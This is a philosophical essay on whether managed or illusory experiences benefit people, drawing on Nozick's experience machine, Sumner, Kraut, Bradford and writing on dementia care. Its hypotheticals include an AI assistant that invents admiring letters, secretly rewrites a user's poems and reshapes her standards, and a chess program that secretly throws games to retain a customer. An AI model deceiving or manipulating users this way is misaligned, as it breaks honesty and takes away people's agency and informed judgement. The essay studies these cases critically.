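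The deceived Ruth is case 3, which comes out worse on both rankings, so we can't use stories of deception to decide which claim is right. The postman's secret admiration is a better test, and in this case many people will share Hawkins's doubts about events. Hawkins imagines a mother whose children flourish because of how she raised them, but live so far away that she never hears how they are. The mother has what she wanted, and it is certainly good for the children, but Hawkins finds it strange to say that it benefits the mother.

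Hawkins is more sympathetic to the claim about knowledge, though she thinks it needs limits. A person seems to need to know the large events of her life, enough of the small ones to have a sense of the whole, the important people, and how her own projects have turned out, but she doesn't have to remember every day. Hawkins suggests that there is a threshold beyond which more of this knowledge adds nothing. A mildly flattering self-image would then do no harm in itself. If a real teacher had called a poem "nice" and the assistant had changed this to "unforgettable", Ruth might still be above the threshold. But she is completely wrong about how her main project has gone and about several people she writes to, so she is probably below it.

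Hawkins also argues that true belief is as good for a person in itself as knowledge. Suppose the assistant invents a postman who keeps a poem in his wallet, and by coincidence such a postman exists, so Ruth's belief is true by luck. We normally want reliable sources because we can't count on luck to keep our beliefs true, but Hawkins thinks the luck itself does not reduce a person's well-being. She admits that she has struggled with this conclusion and that many readers will resist it. It implies, awkwardly, that a lie that happens to be true deprives Ruth of nothing that is good in itself.

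Telling Ruth the truth might not help her even if knowledge is good for people. Hawkins discusses Sumner's example of Asta, who wants to know how her son died in a war and learns that he suffered terribly. If the knowledge haunts Asta for the rest of her life, Hawkins holds that it cannot count as good for her, even though she wanted it, and that the same is true of any knowledge that causes a person suffering like this. Knowledge that causes only temporary disappointment can still be good for a person. So the truth might be worth having if Ruth would grieve for a month and recover, but it might not be if she would never recover.

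### The experience requirement

Sumner accepts the experience requirement: whatever makes our lives better or worse must have "an impact, direct or indirect, on our experience". In the same article, he rejects the view that well-being consists only of states of mind. Hawkins's conditional claim shows how these positions are compatible. A person has to accept a gift before she owns it, but she then owns the gift, not her act of accepting it. Similarly, an event might have to enter Ruth's experience before it could benefit her, even if the benefit was the event itself.

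On this view experientialism is false, because a real admirer gives Ruth something that an invented one cannot. The requirement still holds, because the real admirer affects Ruth's experience by writing the letter she reads. The requirement is easy to confuse with the claim that lives which feel exactly alike must be equally good. Anyone who thinks Molly's life went better than Polly's has to reject that claim but can keep the requirement.

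In her later discussion of the experience machine, Hawkins notes that some philosophers use "experience requirement" for another claim, that a good life must contain good experiences. Sumner's later theory, for example, includes that claim but still allows an undiscovered betrayal to make a person worse off. Hawkins recommends keeping the term for the claim that whatever affects well-being must enter experience.

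If bad facts can harm Ruth only once she knows them, her son has a reason to keep quiet, and so do others who manage someone's experience. Hawkins accepts this uncomfortable consequence of her conditional claim and suggests addressing it by also holding that knowledge is good in itself. Learning that she has no readers would then be both good and bad for Ruth, and whether it was better or worse overall would depend on how bad the news was and how it affected her.

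### Discounting pleasure in falsehoods

Fred Feldman has proposed a hedonism that discounts the pleasure people take in falsehoods. Whether it discounts Ruth's pleasure depends on what she is pleased *about*. She is pleased that a schoolteacher has pinned up her poem, and this is false. Let *k*, between 0 and 1, be the share of its value that such a pleasure keeps. If all her pleasure in the letters is of this kind, they are worth 10*k* to her. When *k* is 1, this is ordinary hedonism, and when *k* is 0, the letters add nothing. For values in between, the letters benefit her, but less than real ones would.

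The letters are better for her than the poetry group only if 10*k* is more than 6, which means a discount of less than 40 per cent. They are always better for her than an empty letterbox, because her misery there would be about something true and would count in full against her well-being. The sums change if some of her pleasure has a true object, as it may when she enjoys a well-turned phrase that is really on the page.

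Justifying a value for *k* is difficult. It also seems odd to apply the same discount to everyone, since some people care much more than others whether what pleases them is true. Under Sumner's later theory, the result depends on the person.

### Would her happiness survive the facts?

Thomas Søbirk Petersen's *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (2008) sets out and criticises the theory in Sumner's 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*. Sumner holds that well-being is authentic happiness. A happy person, in his sense, feels good and judges that her life is going well. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous.

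The information requirement is best understood as a counterfactual, as Hawkins describes it. A person's happiness is informed if learning the facts would not undermine it, whether or not she ever learns them. Petersen's own summary is stricter and excludes any happiness that rests on false beliefs about things that matter to the person. Happiness can therefore meet Hawkins's version and fail Petersen's. If Ruth had a real admirer in Bradford and thought the woman lived in Leeds, some of her happiness might rest on a false belief, but a correction would hardly spoil it.

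Since the truth would break Ruth's heart, her happiness fails the test and the letters add nothing to her well-being. If she would instead laugh and ask the assistant to write more, her happiness would pass, and the letters would be as good for her as real ones. Sumner thinks there is no right way to react, because that is up to the person. Ruth might also refuse to open another letter but still think the winter had been good for her. Her enjoyment would not survive the facts, but her judgement about the past would, and Sumner appears to treat that judgement as decisive for someone looking back.

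The poetry group is better for the heartbroken Ruth than the letters, because her six units there would be authentic. More strangely, the letters are better for her than an empty letterbox. They add nothing to her well-being, but they spare her the misery of finding the letterbox empty, which would lower her well-being because it would be well informed.

The test is hard to apply to someone who cannot take the facts in. Suppose Ruth has advanced dementia, and her son tells her the truth one morning. She cries, forgets by lunchtime, and enjoys her letters again that afternoon. Her happiness has in a sense survived the facts, but because it would survive any facts, we can't use its survival to judge whether the letters are good for her. We could instead imagine Ruth with her understanding restored and ask how she would react. But we would probably be consulting the values she had years ago,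 and whether those should still govern what is good for her is a separate dispute.

Sumner's simpler answer, in a passage Petersen quotes, is to require authenticity only of people with complex cognitive capacities. For creatures without them, it is enough that they can find their lives agreeable or disagreeable. Petersen takes this to cover animals and small children. If it also covers Ruth, her enjoyment of the letters counts in full. Letters that were worth nothing to her at seventy would then be worth ten units a week at eighty-five, because she had become too ill to understand them. That is not absurd, since what is good for a person may change with her abilities. But dementia seldom removes understanding all at once, and it would be strange if the value of the letters changed between her good and bad days.

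The exemption would not apply if Ruth were of sound mind and either faced a perfect illusion or had only the assistant to rely on, because she could understand the truth if anyone told her.

### Petersen's objections

Petersen doubts that the case of the deceived businessman supports the information requirement. Like Weijers, he thinks we have trouble imagining deception that never comes out. He adds that the story leaves out what the man wanted to know. If the man would have preferred not to risk his pleasant life by learning the truth, more people would hesitate to say that he had no well-being. Suppose Ruth had once told her son, "If nobody ever reads them, don't tell me." Inventing letters would still go well beyond keeping silent, but it would seem a little less like acting against her will.

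Petersen also describes a case of misery in which a stranger points a gun at your head, says he will shoot when he reaches ten, counts to ten and walks away. You never learn that the gun was a toy. If experiences that rest on false beliefs can't affect well-being, those terrible seconds were not bad for you, which Petersen finds incredible. Hawkins instead reads Sumner as saying that a person can be worse off than she thinks but never better off, so the terror would count. Sumner would then need to explain why a false belief stops joy from adding to well-being but doesn't stop fear from reducing it. The counterfactual test partly explains this, because most people who learned that the gun was a toy would still say those seconds had been awful. But someone might laugh it off the next day, and it is hard to believe that the terror would therefore not have been bad for him.

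Another objection to Sumner's theory is that a person's informed judgement can change. Suppose Ruth learns the truth at seventy-five and calls the letters a farce. By eighty her values have changed, and she calls that winter one of the best of her life. She is fully informed both times, and Sumner doesn't explain which judgement settles how well off she was. Petersen regards this as a gap in the theory, not a reason to abandon it. The gap is larger if Ruth never learns the truth, because we would have to ask how she would react if she did, and her reaction might depend on when she learned it.

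In Petersen's last case, you have time to visit one of two dying patients in a hospital. One would be delighted, because he wrongly believes that you like him. The other would enjoy the visit only slightly, because he knows that you come to ease your conscience. Sumner also accepts welfarism, the view that only well-being matters morally. If the delighted patient would say, on learning the truth, that your visit had done him no good, Sumner's views together imply that you should give no weight to the great happiness you could bring him.

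Sumner could avoid the problem by giving up welfarism. He could also give inauthentic happiness less weight instead of none, which Petersen says Sumner mentions. The second change seems better, because it is hard to believe that the deceived patient does not benefit at all from the visit, whatever morality requires. But information would then no longer be strictly necessary for well-being, and Sumner's view would be close to Feldman's. The heartbroken Ruth would also get some benefit from her letters.

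### When the manager sets the standard

Sumner's autonomy requirement deals with people who may have their facts right. He argues that we hesitate to take the contentment of a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife at face value because indoctrination or exploitation may have lowered the standards by which they judge their lives, so that they never had a chance to form their own values. Philosophers and economists, notably Jon Elster, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, discuss this as the problem of adaptive preferences. Sumner therefore counts satisfaction with one's life as well-being only when it is autonomous, though he doesn't give a full account of autonomy.

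A managed experience can have this fault even if it contains no false reports. In another version of Ruth's case, the assistant never invents a reader. Whenever she mentions wanting one, it replies that serious poets write without seeking readers, and it praises her when she agrees. After a few years she is content to receive a filing number for each poem. She knows that nobody reads her poems, and no further fact about them would upset her. Her happiness passes the information test, although the assistant has shaped it throughout.

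The two faults can also occur together. An assistant could invent readers and gradually teach Ruth not to care whether they exist, so that she would not mind learning the truth. Because the information test relies on her own standards, whoever controls those standards can make almost any illusion pass it.

On Hawkins's account, Sumner's test for autonomy is also counterfactual: a person's values are authentic if learning where they came from would not undermine them. A thorough manager could make Ruth's values pass this test too, by teaching her to be grateful for the lessons. Petersen's requirement is historical and harder to evade, since it disqualifies satisfaction produced by coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. But everyone's standards come partly from parents, teachers and friends, so a historical test has to distinguish their influence from indoctrination. It also has to allow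 for sensible adjustment, such as Ruth giving up hope of a Nobel Prize at eighty without anyone having manipulated her.

Hedonists have to accept Ruth's contentment with her filing numbers as it stands. So do desire theorists who go by a person's actual desires, since she now gets what she wants. Other desire theorists go by what she would want if she were fully informed and rational, so they can object to her contentment only if better information would change her mind. Kraut can say that she has settled for too little, because he doesn't treat her satisfaction as decisive, and defenders of objective lists can say the same.

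### Objective lists

According to an objective list theory, several things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Heathwood reproduces a long preliminary list by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes pleasure, knowledge, mutual affection, self-expression and good reputation. Heathwood thinks the list should be shorter and would remove health, for example.

Ruth does fairly well on self-expression, but that comes from writing the poems, not from the letters. The letters give her pleasure but no reputation, and the widower doesn't exist, so her affection for him is not mutual. The letters also leave her with false beliefs about something she cares about. They do her some good, but real letters would be better for her.

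Some philosophers combine a list of goods with a demand for enjoyment, and hold that a person benefits only when she enjoys or appreciates something that is really good. They would judge the letters less favorably, because Ruth enjoys the thought of having readers but has none, so she isn't enjoying a real good. She would benefit only from what she enjoys in the writing itself or in the wording of the letters.

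To compare the letters with the poetry group, a list theorist needs to know how much pleasure would make up for the loss of real company and true beliefs, which a list doesn't specify. Griffin would rather run his own life than let a despot give him better experiences, at least if the despot's record would not be "much better" than his own. Sumner raises a similar objection to this view, asking how much better the record would have to be and on what scale anyone could compare the two. Since the letters and the group differ by only four units of pleasure, most list theorists would probably favor the group for Ruth.

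With the figures assumed for Ruth, the verdicts are these:

| Theory | Some benefit? | Equal benefit? | Net benefit over an empty letterbox? | Net benefit over the poetry group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kraut's experientialism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since the group may offer richer experience |
| Desire satisfaction | A little, from her minor wants | No | Depends on how much she wants not to be fooled | No, if she mainly wants to be heard |
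| Feldman's discounted hedonism | Yes, unless the discount is total | No, if there is any discount | Yes | Only if the discount is under 40 per cent |
| Sumner, if the truth would destroy her happiness | No | No | Yes, because the letters spare her a well-informed misery | No |
| Sumner, if her happiness would survive the truth or she is exempt from the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objective list | Yes, through pleasure | No | Depends on the weight of knowledge | Probably not |

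## Doing something and seeming to do it

Ruth writes her own poems, and her hours at the desk are real, whatever the letters are worth to her. The user of the experience machine only feels as if she is writing a great novel, when neither she nor anyone else is writing one.

Nozick's first objection to the experience machine, in 1974, was that we want to do "certain things," and that merely seeming to do them would not satisfy us. In some cases, he added, we want the experience only because we first want to do the thing. Someone who wants to know how it feels to stand on a summit usually wants to climb the mountain, and if she lost interest in climbing it, the feeling would probably lose its appeal too. But Kraut points out that all we want from chocolate cake is the taste, and that we would miss nothing valuable if we got it without chewing or swallowing. So Nozick's objection applies to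 only some of what people do, which is consistent with his phrase "certain things."

Nozick then asked, in brackets, why we want to do these things rather than merely experience them. He didn't answer directly but went on to describe more machines.

### The transformation machine and the result machine

Nozick next objects that someone who has floated in the tank for years is no particular sort of person. There is no answer to whether she is brave, kind or witty. He imagines a transformation machine that would fix this by turning her into whatever sort of person she would like to be, provided she remained herself. Nozick is sure that nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, and he infers that something matters besides our experiences and what we are like. He supposes that the experience machine gives people only experiences that are possible for someone of their sort,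 so that a mismatch between person and experience, such as a coward having the experiences of a hero, can't explain our reluctance.

Perhaps, then, we want to make a difference to the world. The result machine would produce that difference, including its user's contribution to anything she would have done jointly with others.

Suppose Ruth gets all three machines. The transformation machine gives her the ear for poetry and the patience she always wanted. The result machine prints the poems that this better poet would have written, and a real schoolteacher in Leeds pins one above her desk. The experience machine gives Ruth the experience of working on poems each morning, including hunting for rhymes. Ruth still hasn't written any of the poems, even though they reflect who she is, since a different Ruth would have had different poems.

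Some people will think she is missing the main thing, and others that she is missing nothing worth having. Nozick sides with the first group. He was most disturbed that these machines live our lives for us, and he suggested that we want to live, stressing that this is an active verb, in contact with reality. This describes what the machines leave out but doesn't explain why we should want it. He also infers what matters from what we would refuse, an inference Silverstein attacked.

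In 1989 Nozick wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it is important. He was also more specific than before about what this contact includes, listing exploring the world, responding to it, altering it and making new things. He thought the machine also lacked real choice, and that its optional random device would not supply it. The device could keep the user in suspense, but the outcome would depend on chance rather than on her.

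### One game of chess, four explanations

For a person to have actual agency, and not just the feeling of it, three conditions have to hold:

- Her reasoning produces her moves.
- The result depends on her moves.
- The deed she believes she is doing is the one she does.

A hypothetical chess player, Ines, can show the difference between doing something and seeming to do it. Every evening she plays against a program that she believes is strong and trying to beat her. Tonight she wins in forty-one moves. On move 31 the program left a rook undefended, she spotted it with a jolt of excitement, and the rest was easy. The same game, with the same moves and the same jolt, could have come about in at least four ways.

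The program may have played fairly and made a mistake. In that case all three conditions hold.

The chess program may have found the right move and played a worse one, because Ines was losing and the company that makes it wants her back tomorrow. If so, she still thought up her own moves, and she would have lost if she had given away her queen. But she is wrong to believe that she beat a strong opponent playing its best.

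Or the program may follow a script in which she always wins. If she had missed the rook, it would have kept offering her pieces, first a bishop and then its queen, until she could hardly fail. She came up with her moves herself, but she would have won with any others too.

Finally, Ines may be in a tank, with a script that sets both players' moves. The machine gives her the moves and the feeling of having worked them out. She has no opponent, and her reasoning produces nothing.

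| What happened | Her reasoning produces her moves | The result depends on her moves | She does what she believes she is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair play | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly weakened play | Yes | Yes | No |
| A script for the opponent | Yes | No | No |
| A script for both players | No | No | No |

So one, two or all three conditions can fail without changing how the evening feels to Ines, but some failures are easier for her to detect than others. If only the opponent has a script, she can give away her queen and both rooks on purpose and see whether she still wins. A few evenings of this would expose the arrangement. Secretly weakened play is harder to catch, because a deliberate mistake can look just like an honest one. She might need a stronger player to review fifty of her games. If the script covers both players, no test would help her, because the script would include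 the test and its outcome.

The condition about the result needs a qualification. Suppose a program is ready to throw the game if Ines gets into trouble, but she outplays it from the opening and it never has to. She still beat it, even though she would have won whatever she did. Philosophers use cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for things they could not have prevented. Help that was available but never used takes nothing away from her win. What matters is how much the program's help contributed to the win in the game Ines actually played, and in the scripted game it had already stepped in by move 31.

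More help doesn't necessarily make the result depend less on Ines. Some made-up figures show why.

| Opponent | Wins in 100 games, playing her best | Wins in 100 games, playing carelessly | Difference her effort makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Secretly weakened | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Scripted to lose | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Ines's effort makes twice as much difference against the weakened program as it does in fair play. Good teachers know this, and find opponents their pupils can beat by concentrating. The help makes the game less difficult, and its secrecy gives her a false belief about what she has done. If the program openly gave up a rook before the first move, as strong players sometimes do for weaker ones, her win would be a smaller achievement than a win in fair play, but she would know exactly what she had achieved.

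### Achievement, rigged success and secret help

A rigged game may deprive Ines of an achievement. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, summarises the theory of her book *Achievement* (2015). On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently causes a product. The product needn't have any value. Being on top of Everest is worth nothing in itself, but climbing there is a great achievement, while getting there by helicopter is hardly one at all. Difficulty varies with the person, so tying his shoelaces is an achievement for Jim, who has one arm. The competence requirement excludes successes by people who are hopelessly confused about what they are doing, but it doesn't exclude every success that involved luck, such as the development of penicillin.

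Bradford also offers an answer to Nozick's question. She is a perfectionist, meaning that she thinks a person's good lies in exercising characteristically human capacities. Reason is the usual example, and she adds the will. On her view, achievements are good for us because they are difficult, which exercises the will, and done competently, which exercises reason. She finds support in hobbies, since people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. They probably enjoy it, as a hedonist will say, but they seem to enjoy it partly because it is hard, which is at least what Bradford's theory would lead us to expect.

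If the program will lose to any moves, winning isn't difficult, even if Ines finds it hard to choose hers. She also doesn't seem to cause the win competently. That requires "the right sort of understanding about the final product", according to Bradford's book as quoted in Epoché Magazine, but Ines thinks she forced the win.

How much misunderstanding would disqualify her? According to von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, Bradford measures competence by a person's justified true beliefs about how her actions lead to the result. A belief has more weight if it covers more of the causal chain. Her degree of competence is then

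*C* = *K* / *T*,

where *K* is the total weight of the justified true beliefs that she has about the activity, and *T* is the total weight of those that she could have. Say that *T* is 100 and that Ines has 60 in a fair game, so that *C* is 0.6. Say also that 20 of her 60 come from one belief about the whole game, that her attack forces the win. In the rigged game this belief is false, and *C* falls to 0.4. The deception costs her a lot because it concerns the whole chain, but she keeps the rest, since her knight really did attack two pieces at once. Whether 0.4 is enough depends on where we put the threshold.

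Beliefs may not be the right measure of competence. Bradford gives the example of Rudy, a good driver who thinks his car runs on AA batteries, and holds that he would be a more competent driver if he understood the engine. Von Kriegstein replies that Rudy would only be a better mechanic, or better at talking about cars. He adds the example of Ben, who knows everything about driving but has never been in a car and is not a competent driver at all. Von Kriegstein proposes instead that someone reaches a goal competently only if her actions make success likely and she acts as she does for that reason.

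Ines's case is clearer under this condition. When the program follows a script for losing, her win is certain before she touches a piece, so her moves don't make it likely. When the program secretly weakens its play, careful moves raise her chances from 10 to 90 per cent, and she makes them in order to win, so she meets the condition. That seems right, because she did outplay a weakened program. Winning was easier than she thinks, so if it counts as an achievement, it is smaller than the one she is proud of.

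Bradford's explanation of why achievement is good has a problem, because it also applies to much of the rigged game. Ines concentrates just as hard in that game and calculates just as far ahead. If the good lies in exercising will and reason, she gets most of it, even though nothing she does affects the result. A perfectionist could say that people exercise reason less well when they are wrong about what they are doing, but that would explain a small loss more easily than a large one. Anyone who thinks the rigged win is worth far less to Ines has to hold that succeeding is good for her in addition to the effort and skill she puts in.

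She gets none of this good when the script covers both players, because she then does no reasoning. In this respect, the two scripts differ more from each other than the rigged game differs from the fair one.

Someone who wins whatever she does will probably stop concentrating after a few months, and her game will get worse. This further harm from the arrangement would not show in a single evening, but an observer could measure it over time.

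### Real choices in unreal places

An interactive machine could show Ines a board and wait for her to make a move, though most people picture Nozick's machine as playing back a recording. Crisp's example of a virtual Kilimanjaro uses an interactive machine.

Chess loses very little on an interactive machine, because checkmate depends on the rules and the positions of the pieces, not on what the pieces are made of. If the opponent is trying to win, Ines meets all three conditions with respect to the game, though she is wrong about where she is sitting.

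A person on the machine can also still have a character. Suppose that Ines, still on the machine, sees a child at the window of a burning house and runs inside. Neither the child nor the fire is real, but she believed they were, and she went in terrified when she could have stayed on the pavement. Her choice shows what sort of person she is. Nozick's charge that someone in the tank is an "indeterminate blob" therefore doesn't apply to her, though it may apply to someone who experiences a recording.

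She did choose, but she didn't save anyone, because a rescue requires somebody in danger, just as comforting requires somebody who is unhappy. Proving a theorem or composing a fugue depends much less on the outside world. So a person in an interactive machine can really do some things but only attempt others. The same can happen without a machine, as when Ruth writes to the widower.

Other people could make up for some of this. Nozick imagined a machine that gives everyone matching parts of the same illusion, which he thought less objectionable but still objectionable. He doesn't say whether its users can affect one another. If they can, and if the widower is another user who has really lost his wife, then Ruth can comfort him, and the tank seems to take nothing away from that.

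Ines would still depend on whoever runs the machine. If the operator can switch her from an honest opponent to a scripted one mid-game, the operator controls how much agency she has, and she couldn't tell when the switch happened.

### If only the experience of activity counts

Kraut accepts that activity matters, but only for the sake of the experience it brings. In his list of things that make a life go well, he replaces accomplishment with a *sense* of accomplishment. But if a machine only gave someone a dreamlike picture of herself turning pages and thinking "how interesting", without a single word reaching her, Kraut says she would get nothing of value from the book. If a better machine let her take in every sentence, argue with the author and be surprised by the ending, he thinks she would have everything of value that a reader gets. Nozick might object that she isn't affecting anything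 in the world. Kraut replies that neither is anyone absorbed in a novel, and that only a philistine would think less of her life for it.

His 2018 book, *The Quality of Life*, makes a more ambitious argument, which Theunissen sets out and criticises in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being* (2023). The argument concerns someone listening to a concert on the machine. If she isn't thinking about the music, her experience doesn't match a real listener's. If a technician supplies her thoughts, they will seem to her to be someone else's. And nobody can give her the experience of thinking without the thinking, because having a thought occur to you is the same as experiencing it occur to you. So a machine that delivers the full experience has to leave her active.

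This argument doesn't show that the script for both players is impossible, because it doesn't show that Ines must work out a combination to have the experience of working it out. It shows only that a thought that follows from the one before it is different from a thought that merely comes after it, and a person needn't feel that difference. People dream that they have solved a problem and feel a great sense of insight, then wake up and find that the solution was nonsense. A script could give Ines a winning knight move together with that sense of insight.

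Theunissen makes a related point about understanding. A listener may feel that she is following how a piece of music fits together when her mind is really wandering. If this feels the same as understanding, Kraut has to say that things are going equally well for her and for a listener who does understand. He seems willing to, because he says that a mathematician has the same experience whether or not her reasoning amounts to a proof. Theunissen finds this implausible, since one person has done what she was trying to do and the other hasn't. Kraut would also lose his answer to Nozick, which relied on there being no gap between doing these things and experiencing them. If real understanding feels different, Kraut can say that it is worth more. But then nobody can order it from the machine in advance, because a listener who is really active may fail to understand.

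The conditions of actual agency make it hard to guarantee another person the satisfaction of success. A manager who wants Ines to feel every evening that she has won a hard game can supply her moves, fix the result, or give her an easy game and tell her it is hard. Each of these breaks at least one of the conditions, but if he does none of them, she will sometimes lose.

Theunissen thinks the difference between doing something and seeming to do it is easier to see when the activity has a product. She considers an example Kraut discusses, in which two novelists do the same imaginative work, one in the real world and one on the machine. When they finish, only the novelist in the real world has a book. Kraut holds that this makes no difference to how well their lives are going, and neither does whether anyone reads the real book. Theunissen disagrees on both counts. Someone might find the real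 book in the back of a library, so its author has made something of value, which is what she set out to do. If people do read it with understanding, the author has succeeded more fully, and Theunissen thinks this is good for the author even if she never hears of it. The pleasure of success is a fitting sign of success, but people don't write novels for that pleasure.

On this view Ruth is better off than the novelist on the machine, because her poems are in a drawer where somebody might find them. The letters give her the pleasure that ought to come with being read, even though nobody has read her poems.

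The part about unknown readers will not persuade everyone. Those who doubted that the secretly admiring postman improved Ruth's life will doubt this too, for the same reason. The argument is stronger when it concerns the quality of a novel, because that depends largely on what the author did and not on whether a stranger later finds the book in the library. We can accept that an activity has to succeed by standards outside the person's mind without counting everything that happens afterwards as part of her success.

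Kraut's main support for his own view is a case adapted from Aristotle, who thought that a virtuous person who slept through her whole life would not be living well. In Kraut's version, as Theunissen reports it, a mathematician solves in her sleep a problem that has plagued her for years and remembers nothing in the morning. The night's work seems worthless to her, and Kraut concludes that the value of solving problems lies in the conscious experience of exploring them. Theunissen replies that an activity may have to be conscious to be good for us without the consciousness being what is good about it. She also offers another explanation, that the work was wasted because the mathematician can't write up the proof, discuss it or publish it.

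A small change to the case favours her explanation. Suppose the mathematician wakes with no memory of the night, but finds the whole proof on the notepad by her bed, in her own handwriting. Her experience while asleep was no richer than before. Yet she seems to have gained something, and she would surely say that she had solved the problem. (Kraut could answer that the gain lies in the experiences she will have when she reads the proof.)

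### When a machine supplies the moves

In March 2016 a computer program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion of the board game Go, in four games out of five. An employee of DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, placed the program's stones on the board. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm (2023) asks whether the employee had in effect acquired the ability to play better than Lee.

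The chess games left out a case like his. The result depended on where he placed the stones, and he knew he was placing them for a program, but the moves didn't come from his own reasoning. If he had worn a hidden earpiece and claimed the wins as his own, he would have been cheating, and he would have known it.

Nyholm gives reasons for and against calling this an enhancement of the man's abilities. The case in favour uses Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, on which a person and a tool can form a single thinking system. This requires, among other things, that the parts affect each other, that they guide behaviour together as a mind would, and that the whole becomes less capable without the tool. If the man and AlphaGo formed such a system, the reasoning behind the moves was partly his. That stretches the idea a long way, since he seems to have done little more than make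 the moves by hand. Someone who argues with a program for an hour and rejects half its suggestions has a better claim to a share of the reasoning.

Nyholm and his co-authors argue that people who type a request into ChatGPT probably don't deserve credit for the text that comes out, because typing the request takes no particular talent or effort. Bradford's account supports a similar conclusion, since producing text this way is hardly difficult.

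These people know that a machine is doing the work. Now suppose that Ruth's assistant finds her real readers but secretly rewrites her poems before sending them out, and puts the new versions in her drawer as well. She rereads them and thinks they are better than she remembered. A schoolteacher pins one up, and a widower says that it got him through February. In the original case Ruth wrote the poems herself and had no readers, whereas what these readers admire is mostly the assistant's work. She wouldn't notice the difference, and it isn't obvious which case is worse for her. The second is better if she mainly wants company, because she and the widower can really write to each other, but if she mainly wants to make something good, she was better off with her own unread poems.

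Philosophers have discussed the open version of this loss as a problem about work. John Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation undermines people's achievements and so makes their jobs less meaningful. They call this an "achievement gap", the reverse of the responsibility gap that arises when a machine causes harm and it is unclear whom to blame. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, agrees that automation threatens meaningful work, but finds the claim about gaps much less worrying and argues that it rests on several conceptual ambiguities. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (2025) separates the weak claim that automation may open some gaps from the strong claim that it may leave people with fewer chances of achievement at work overall. It argues against the strong claim by describing situations in which automation makes work more meaningful.

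The strong claim is partly about how common favourable situations are, and describing them can't show that. A program that takes over a clerk's filing may free her for harder work, or it may leave her watching the program file. Either way she can see what has happened, and she can complain, retrain or look for achievement outside work. A translator whose software silently corrects her mistakes as she types can't respond in these ways, because she doesn't know it is happening. She may lose much of the achievement but feel just as proud, so she will have no reason to look for achievement elsewhere.

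## People who can no longer take in the truth

The translator would understand if somebody told her what her software was doing. A person with advanced dementia might not understand her situation however patiently somebody explained it, yet she may be content. To decide whether a managed experience is good for her, we have to choose whether to judge it by what she cares about now or by what she cared about while she could still understand.

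Nora is an invented example. She could not stand people lying to her. When her sister hid their father's cancer from her out of kindness, Nora refused to speak to her for a year. She now has advanced dementia. Her husband Tom died six years ago, and at about four every afternoon she asks where he is. If her daughter tells her, Nora weeps as though hearing it for the first time, and by evening she has forgotten. If her daughter says that Tom is at work, Nora can't detect the lie or correct it, and she nods, puts out two cups and hums to herself.

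### Margo and her directive

Philosophers have mostly discussed such patients in cases where more is at stake than an afternoon's grief. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the best-known case. The neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, while he was at medical school. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and didn't seem to remember anyone's name. Firlik thought her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks readers to suppose that Margo had once signed an advance directive, which gives written instructions for future medical care, refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. The question is whether her doctors should now let her die of a treatable illness.

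The usual legal answer puts the earlier Margo first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, whoever decides for her should follow her directive. If she left none, they should work out what she would have wanted, and fall back on what is good for people in general only if they know too little about her. But lawyers originally developed the first two standards for patients who had lost consciousness and so could not have acquired new interests. Margo has new interests, including her painting.

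Dworkin argues that letting Margo die would respect her autonomy and also be best for her. He divides a person's interests into two kinds. Her experiential interests are in things she does because she likes the experience, such as eating when she is hungry. Her critical interests are in whatever she judges to make a life good. Dworkin thinks nobody can form a critical interest without some view of her life as a whole, and Margo has lost hers. Since she can't replace her old critical interests, they remain in force, and they matter more than her enjoyment of the painting.

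Events can satisfy Margo's critical interests without her noticing, just as they can satisfy desires on a desire theory. Dworkin thinks a death in keeping with her convictions could complete her life as a good last scene completes a play, even though she would no longer see its point.

On this view, Nora still has a critical interest in honesty, because she wanted people to be straight with her, and merely feeling that they were would not have satisfied her. Each "he's at work" therefore sets back that interest, while the comfort it brings serves a less important one. It doesn't follow that she would be better off hearing the truth and weeping. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) objects that the smallest gain in a person's critical interests can't be worth more than sparing her intense and prolonged pain, and an hour of fresh grief every day comes close to that kind of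 pain.

Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, objects more broadly that Dworkin and several like-minded writers give hardly any weight to the contentment of people with dementia. She also questions their idea that dementia can retroactively damage what a person valued earlier. Her doubt seems right in Nora's case, because a fib from Nora's daughter at the end doesn't make thirty years of accurate books and plain speaking any less honest.

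### What she can still value

In a 1986 article that Franklin-Hall quotes, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that the interests of patients who can't decide for themselves depend on their present physical and mental capacities. Dignity and privacy matter to most competent adults, but Dresser calls it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients whose minds are severely impaired. Byers reports that she also considers directives about dementia poorly informed, because people can't know beforehand how their values and enjoyment of life will change.

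If Nora no longer understands what a lie is, then on Dresser's view she has lost her interest in honesty, just as other patients lose their interest in privacy. Her daughter's answer comforts her and deprives her of nothing. This view makes Nora's well-being much easier to judge, since her daughter only has to look at her. It also means that an illness can cancel a person's strongest conviction by destroying her ability to understand it, which Dworkin finds unacceptable.

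The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska looks for a position between them. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she disputes Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can't form critical interests. She thinks people keep the capacity to value things after they lose their grasp of their life as a whole. According to Carter, she distinguishes valuing something from merely wanting it by three features. A person who values something thinks she is right to value it, her sense of her own worth depends partly on it, and it matters to her regardless of the experiences it brings. Someone with a very poor memory can meet all three conditions. She may be convinced that helping others is good but have no idea how to go about it, in which case the person deciding for her should help her act on that conviction.

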